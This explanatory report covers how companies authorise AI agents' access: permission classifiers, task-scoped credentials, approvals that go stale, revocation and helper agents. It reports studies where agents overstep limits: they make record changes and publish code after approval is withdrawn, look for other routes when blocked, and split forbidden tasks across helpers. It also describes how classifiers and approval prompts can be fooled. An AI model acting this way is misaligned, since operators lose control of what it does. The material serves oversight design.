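The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier may lack information that would show whether an action is harmless or dangerous.

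In Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own use. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic may have changed the classifier since the post.

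In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, 86 per cent failed to refuse a dangerous command. The classifier's figures look much better, but the two tests used different actions, so they don't show how a person and the classifier would compare on the same requests.

A blocked agent can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If each of three attempts had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 43 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to block similar attempts for the same reason. Still, the miss rate for a single action understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

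The classifier also controls only how the agent uses its rights, not which rights it holds. Claude Code normally runs on a developer's computer with her credentials, so an action that gets past the classifier runs with all her permissions. If the insurance company instead used such a classifier to approve requests for short-lived, narrow credentials, a mistaken approval would expose one table for half an hour.

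### Predicting permissions from the task

Software could also predict which permissions a task will need before the agent starts, and issue only those. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea. Noyan, an independent researcher, argues that companies settled for broad roles because working out the permissions for every task each employee did would have taken too much time. An agent's task, by contrast, arrives as text that software can read at once.

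The test used 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An independent expert who labelled tasks separately agreed almost perfectly with these labels.

Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate. The full system grants a permission only if the department's role also allows it, and a set of rules then removes dangerous combinations. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the right to make web requests, except in the data department, whose ordinary work requires both.

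To measure exposure, Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions are weighted 3, eight are weighted 2 and three are weighted 1, so an agent with all 15 scores 31. The table shows how much of that exposure each arrangement removed, on average, across the 100 test tasks.

| Arrangement | Risk-weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
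|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% | 0% |
| Role limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limits, classifier and rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The baseline gives every agent every permission, which a company would seldom do, so it exaggerates the benefit of every other arrangement. A more useful comparison is with an agent that already has only its department's role. Adding the classifier removed 78 per cent of the exposure that remained under those role limits.

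The measure also counts the removal of a necessary permission as an improvement, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. The rise from 84.2 to 84.4 per cent came entirely from two tasks in which the role limits removed a permission the task required.

A perfect system would have scored no more than about 86 per cent on exposure. The classifier's grants had an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 was unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36 of the 31 points on average. The classifier was therefore already close to the best possible score, and its main weakness was withholding permissions that the tasks needed.

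Noyan set two conditions for deployment before running the experiments. The classifier had to withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, and its precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to average at least 0.90. Its precision was 0.915, but it withheld a needed permission on 21 per cent of tasks. Stricter and looser settings also failed to meet both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, withheld a needed permission on only 11 per cent of tasks at a comparable setting. But it granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the classifier.

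If the insurance company's agents carried out 120 tasks a day with the same failure rate, about 28 would stop for lack of a permission. The company could send those to the team leader, but he would not see the tasks that had received more access than they needed. If the stopped tasks failed instead, engineers would have a strong reason to give the agents the broad role back.

The unnecessary grants were concentrated in a few permissions. The right to read the database accounted for a quarter of them and about a third of the remaining risk. Noyan concludes that a better classifier would not solve the problem, because this permission covers harmless and sensitive data alike. The insurance company would need separate permissions for its price list and its customers' medical claims before any approver, human or software, could grant one without the other.

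The rules made no difference because the classifier never let a forbidden combination through. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of legitimate tasks there. The rules removed a permission whenever the department's role contained a dangerous pair, even if the task used only one of the two. Noyan proposes acting only when an agent that has used one permission in the pair tries to use the other, but has not tested this.

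All the test tasks were honest, so the test left out the situation the system is meant for. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description. Such an attack should be harder when a monitoring system writes the description than when the agent takes its task from a customer's email. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the results may be worse in other departments.

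### Predicting what a person would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what access a person would allow instead of what access a task needs. They recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and answered 20 questions, each about whether it could share their data with a particular tool, such as passport details with a travel booking service. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or ask the assistant to check again next time.

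The researchers then built a system that combined a language model, which read each person's earlier answers and details such as their age and attitude to privacy, with a second method that drew on people who had answered similarly. In a test on 7,563 decisions from 181 people, the system predicted 85.1 per cent correctly. On the 25.9 per cent of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time.

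The 85.1 per cent accuracy is less impressive given that people had allowed 69 per cent of the requests, so software that approved everything would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the system was right 66.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than approving everything. Answers from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent. Even with the full history, it approved about 15 per cent of the requests that people had refused.

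The test also left out every answer in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again. Those are probably the doubtful cases, where an approver would most want help. The scenarios were hypothetical too, and someone who says an imaginary assistant may always share her bank details might hesitate over a real one.

A system that perfectly predicted people's choices about sharing data would also copy their mistakes. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for some data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Fewer than one in five participants made the appropriate choice for at least 90 per cent of the data types they saw.

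Copying a person's preferences is reasonable for her own data, because she is entitled to share more than a task requires. But the team leader approves access to the customer database on behalf of the company and its customers. A model trained on his past decisions would also copy his careless approvals, as rules drawn from past approvals would. The company could still use such a model to pick out requests he would normally refuse and send them to him, as long as it doesn't treat a predicted approval as permission.

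## Whether an approval still holds when the agent acts

An approval can be correct when a person, a rule or a model grants it and out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the insurance company's repair agent receives a credential at 2:10 a.m., valid for 30 minutes, and spends the first 20 checking the midnight backup. Meanwhile, the engineer on call repairs the claims table by hand and closes the fault report. At 2:30 the agent starts the restore. The credential is still valid and covers the command, so the gateway allows it. The restore erases the engineer's repair and every claim customers have filed since midnight.

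Waiting for an approver lengthens the time between an agent's request and its action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's proposed command, sends it to an approver and lets the agent do other work in the meantime. After approval, the system runs the command exactly as proposed, so the agent can't change it while waiting, but the database can still change. If the team leader approves the 2:10 request when he wakes at seven, the system restores the table without accounting for any changes made in those nearly five hours.

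### Five conditions at the moment of change

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service making a change should check the agent's authority at the time of the change, regardless of earlier checks. For the claims table, that service is the database or the gateway in front of it. Five conditions have to hold when the change takes effect.

| Condition | What must be true when the table changes | How the 2:30 restore could fail it |
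|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval for this exact change is in force | The team leader has withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The engineer has already repaired the table |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The safety copy of the damaged table is unfinished |
| Binding | The command is the one the approval covers | The agent is restoring the payments table |
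| Eligibility | The route by which the change arrives is still open | The company has cancelled this run of the agent |

Checking the five separately is not enough. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 allows a change to version 7 of a customer service ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. An approver gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

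An agent now tries to change the ticket. A faulty service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval refers to the current version. Approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, so the service allows the change, although no approval in force covers version 8. A correct service tests each approval against every condition. Approval 3 fails because the ticket has changed, and approval 4 fails because the approver withdrew it. If approval 4 were still in force, the service would allow the change, since an outdated approval doesn't cancel a valid one.

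Santos-Grueiro used proof-checking software to confirm that this method never accepts a change without a complete approval. The proof assumes that every change passes through the checking service, that the approval records are honest, and that the company's rules list every fact an approval depends on. The last assumption is probably the hardest to meet. If the rules listed neither the fault report nor the state of the table, the 2:30 restore would satisfy all five conditions and still destroy the engineer's work.

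Listing too much, on the other hand, causes needless refusals. The claims table changes whenever a customer files a claim, so requiring it to stay unchanged would block almost every daytime restore. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval depended on a whole record, and editing a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals for every model. The company would do better to list only the damaged rows and the fault report.

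### Approvals that did not cover what happened

Santos-Grueiro also looked for this kind of failure in products that people use. Seventeen security advisories, in which vendors describe a flaw and name the version that fixes it, describe an action that went beyond what a user or a policy had approved. Thirteen are for OpenClaw, and two each are for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code.

In five of them, the approval was sound at first but still applied after something changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even after someone had rewritten its contents. In another case, a queued action ran even though the operator had tightened the policy after approving the action.

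In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor showed users a command without some of the arguments that determine what it does. OpenClaw could apply the approval for a file transfer on one machine to a transfer on another. A Claude Code user who approved a fixed version of a plugin could instead receive the latest code on a branch with the same name. Acting sooner after approval would not have prevented any of these, because the approval never matched the action.

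The 17 cases do not show how often approvals fail, because most concern one product and all involve flaws that vendors had already fixed. Santos-Grueiro left out four more advisories that were open to interpretation. An AI agent independently applied the same selection rules and agreed on 18 of the 21 advisories.

Some mismatches between an approval and the agent's action come from what the approval refers to. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), several products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool the agent calls, not to the literal command. Even approval of the literal command can cover more than the approver intended. Suppose the team leader approves "delete backups older than 30 days" when two backups match. If a third passes 30 days before the command runs, the agent deletes that one too.

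*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent. In tests on 1,377 actions proposed by AI models, 7.8 per cent had a broader effect than the user had approved when the approval was for the tool, the session or the arguments. The paper's alternative rehearses the action without carrying it out, shows the user the actual result (such as "these two backups"), and checks just before execution that the result has not become broader. It let through no broadened effects and blocked no harmless actions. The tests took place in four controlled settings, so rates in ordinary use may differ. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) takes a similar approach and also makes each approval usable only once, so an agent can't repeat an approved payment.

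An attacker who controls an agent can also make it misdescribe a command to the user. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that approval prompts often contain the agent's own summary, which the attacker can forge. Weng designed a separate program that reads the real command, describes it to the user and records its digital fingerprint. The program then rejects anything the agent submits with a different fingerprint. It rejected all three substitutions Weng tried, but this test checked that the mechanism works and did not measure how well it resists attack.

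Describing commands accurately proved harder. On 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary system programs, Weng's prototype let 10.0 per cent through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, it marked 87.0 per cent as impossible to inspect and prompted the user for 95.9 per cent. Anyone who used it all day would soon develop approval fatigue. Weng also assumed, but did not build, the parts that force every action through the program and keep the agent away from the approval screen. A matching fingerprint proves that the command is the same one, but not that the approval still stands.

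### What agents do when an approval has gone

An agent could in principle notice by itself that its authority had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 office tasks, each of which ended in a lasting change such as an update to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model and arrangement, something changed partway through, such as an approver withdrawing the approval or someone editing the record. The agent was told nothing in one arrangement, received a notice in another, and could choose to look up the current status in the third. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

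| Model | No signal | Notice | Status lookup available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column is partly unfair to the agents, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agents could have found the change, but every model completed at least half of those tasks without authority. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

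Notices worked well for the three stronger models. A lookup helped only GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in 12. A company that withdraws an approval should therefore tell the agent instead of expecting it to check. But a notice can arrive too late. Qwen made 15 unauthorised changes despite a notice, and 12 of them were already on their way before the notice could reach it.

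In a second test, agents did real programming work. Each model fixed two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and then published the result, twice under each arrangement. In one arrangement, somebody silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read it. A publishing service that checked only that the code was in the expected state still let through all 12 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet. A service that also checked the permission as it published let through none of the 12 attempts made after permission was withdrawn, and all 12 in the runs where it still stood.

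The contrast follows from the design, since a service that never checks a permission can't enforce it. The agents' behaviour is more informative. None of the three looked up the permission before first trying to publish, although the instructions gave the command for it. Their code passed its tests every time, so a company that judged its agents only by finished work would have counted the 12 unauthorised publications as successes. Qwen and Gemma seldom finished the programming, so their runs provide little evidence about publishing.

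Checking at the last moment takes little time. Santos-Grueiro's checking program added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The baseline was a simpler program that enforced the same rules, so the figure excludes the time needed to contact a separate approval service. Even the whole process is negligible compared with a restore that takes minutes.

Simultaneous changes are a larger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to stop, because the first change had made their approvals out of date. A single agent can also invalidate its own approvals. All five models at some point sent two changes to one ticket in a single message, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the checking service rejected the second. The approver may well have wanted both, so the company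 should let one approval cover a pair of related changes.

### What a refusal stops

Refusing the agent's further requests stops it only when it next needs new access, and the access it already holds keeps working. If the team leader decides at 2:20 to stop the repair agent but only refuses new requests, the agent can still restore the table until 2:40.

The length of the window therefore determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If the decision to stop comes at a random moment in a 30-minute window, the agent keeps its access for another 15 minutes on average. In a 24-hour window, the average is 12 hours.

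| What the company does at 2:20 | What this stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses new requests | Later steps that need new access | Anything the credential allows until 2:40 |
| Withdraws the credential, and the gateway rechecks it at each change | Changes the agent has not yet made | Use of any other access the agent holds |
| Cancels the agent's run | Further planning by the agent | Actions already under way may finish |

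The middle row works only if the withdrawal reaches the gateway promptly. Cloud services can take minutes to apply a withdrawal, for agents as for human administrators. When approvals and the database belong to separate systems, Santos-Grueiro's design has the approval service issue a single-use pass for one exact change. The pass expires quickly but stays valid until then even if the approval is withdrawn. In tests across two cloud machines, every change succeeded with one-second passes when the workers were changing different records. Passes that short cut the delay in stopping the agent from a quarter of an hour to about a second.

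Cancelling an agent's plan may not stop all of it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six toolkits for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back only that action, while another action from the same step went ahead. Suppose the repair agent asks to delete an old backup and in the same step emails customers about the fault. The team leader refuses the deletion, thinking that he has halted the plan, but the email has already gone. Of 1,200 runs with live AI models, 215 carried out an action this way. On more ordinary tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise. Khan also found actions that took effect after a toolkit had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

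A refused agent may also take another route. In the publishing test, the instructions told agents to use a separate test site if they lost permission to publish to the real one. After a refusal, they did so in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Using the test site was legitimate because they had a separate permission for it. But a company that wants an agent to stop altogether has to withdraw every permission the agent could use instead.

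Stopping the agent also does not undo its changes or take back what it has sent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares a customer's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails, the restaurant still has the address. A check at the moment of change has to cover sending information as well as editing the database, or it will miss the actions that are hardest to reverse.

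### Long tasks and repeated requests

Most stretches of agent work seem to be short, which suits short access windows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, so a one-hour window would be 80 times as long as needed. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly.

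These are times between a person's interventions, and one task can contain many such intervals. The data come from a single product and end in early 2026, so agents may run for longer now. Anthropic warns against confusing these times with a better-known estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which put Claude Opus 4.5 at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. An agent may finish such tasks much sooner.

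Just-in-time access works less well for the rare long runs. Suppose the insurance company has an agent move 40 database tables to a new system overnight, which takes six hours. If the agent receives one six-hour window, somebody decides once, and a stolen credential or a mistaken plan can do damage for six hours. With half-hour windows, the agent makes 12 requests, 11 of them to extend access it already has, which amounts to a renewable grant with a very short term. Ten such agents would make 120 requests a night, as many as the company's 40 administrators made in a day in the earlier example.

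People tend to drop repeated approvals. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible for a programmer at her desk, but it doesn't work for an agent that moves database tables overnight with nobody watching.

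Models that persist through long runs also have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding safeguards, including monitoring of whole runs.

A rule can handle the 11 renewals if it checks conditions that could have changed. For example, it could extend the window only if the job is still open, the tables moved so far match the originals, and nobody has asked for a halt. A rule that checks only whether the agent is still running would be automatic renewal again.

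Dividing the job by step works better than dividing it by time. When the agent finished a table, it would lose access to that table and request access to the next. That makes 40 requests, but each is for something new, and software can check it against a plan the team leader approved at the start. He makes one decision, about a plan he can read in the afternoon. If he calls a halt, the agent finishes or abandons one table, and the others are either moved or untouched. With time-based windows, access could run out partway through a table, so the company would also need a way to complete or reverse a half-finished copy.

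This depends on knowing the steps in advance, so it suits moving tables better than finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault. For an investigation, the company could give the agent read access for a longer period and require a new request for each change.

### Helper agents

An agent with a large job may start helper agents and give each one part of its access. In the hierarchy that Surapani and colleagues describe, authority passes from a person to the organisation that runs the agent, then to the main agent, and then to its helpers. In a well-designed system, authority can shrink at each step but never grow.

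*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) turns this into a calculation. A helper may use only the tools that every agent above it in the chain may also use. If the main agent can read fault reports and copy tables, and the helper's own settings allow it to copy and delete tables, the helper can only copy them. If any agent in the chain needs approval for an action, the whole chain needs it, so a main agent can't avoid the team leader by giving a restricted task to a helper with looser rules. This is a proof about a model of such a system, and it doesn't cover a helper that can use its own password without going through the chain.

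Each grant must also end no later than the one it came from. Without this limit, a main agent whose access ends at 2:40 could give a helper 30 minutes of access at 2:39. That helper could do the same for a second helper at 3:08, and the second helper could work until 3:38, nearly an hour after the team leader's approval ran out.

Withdrawing an approval must also stop any helpers acting under it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a second agent may keep acting as if consent still held after the person has withdrawn it. A helper that carries a copy of the approval has no way to learn of the withdrawal. If the database instead checks the team leader's original approval at each change, one withdrawal stops the main agent and every helper at their next change. Santos-Grueiro's fifth condition covers the related case where the main agent cancels a helper whose finished work is waiting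 to be used. The approval may still be in force, but the cancelled helper's route is closed and its work should not go through.

When several helpers report to one agent, that agent can also combine parts of different approvals. One helper might return with an approval that is still in force but refers to an old version of a record, and another with the current version and a withdrawn approval. The main agent could then pair the approval still in force with the current version, as in the example of approvals 3 and 4. Helpers can also divide a forbidden task into permitted parts. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues studied, one helper could do the copying and another the sending. The company therefore also has to record where each file's contents came from, whichever agent wrote the file.

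Few experiments have tested this. One of Santos-Grueiro's two programming tasks used a helper agent, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the test did not isolate the effect of delegation.
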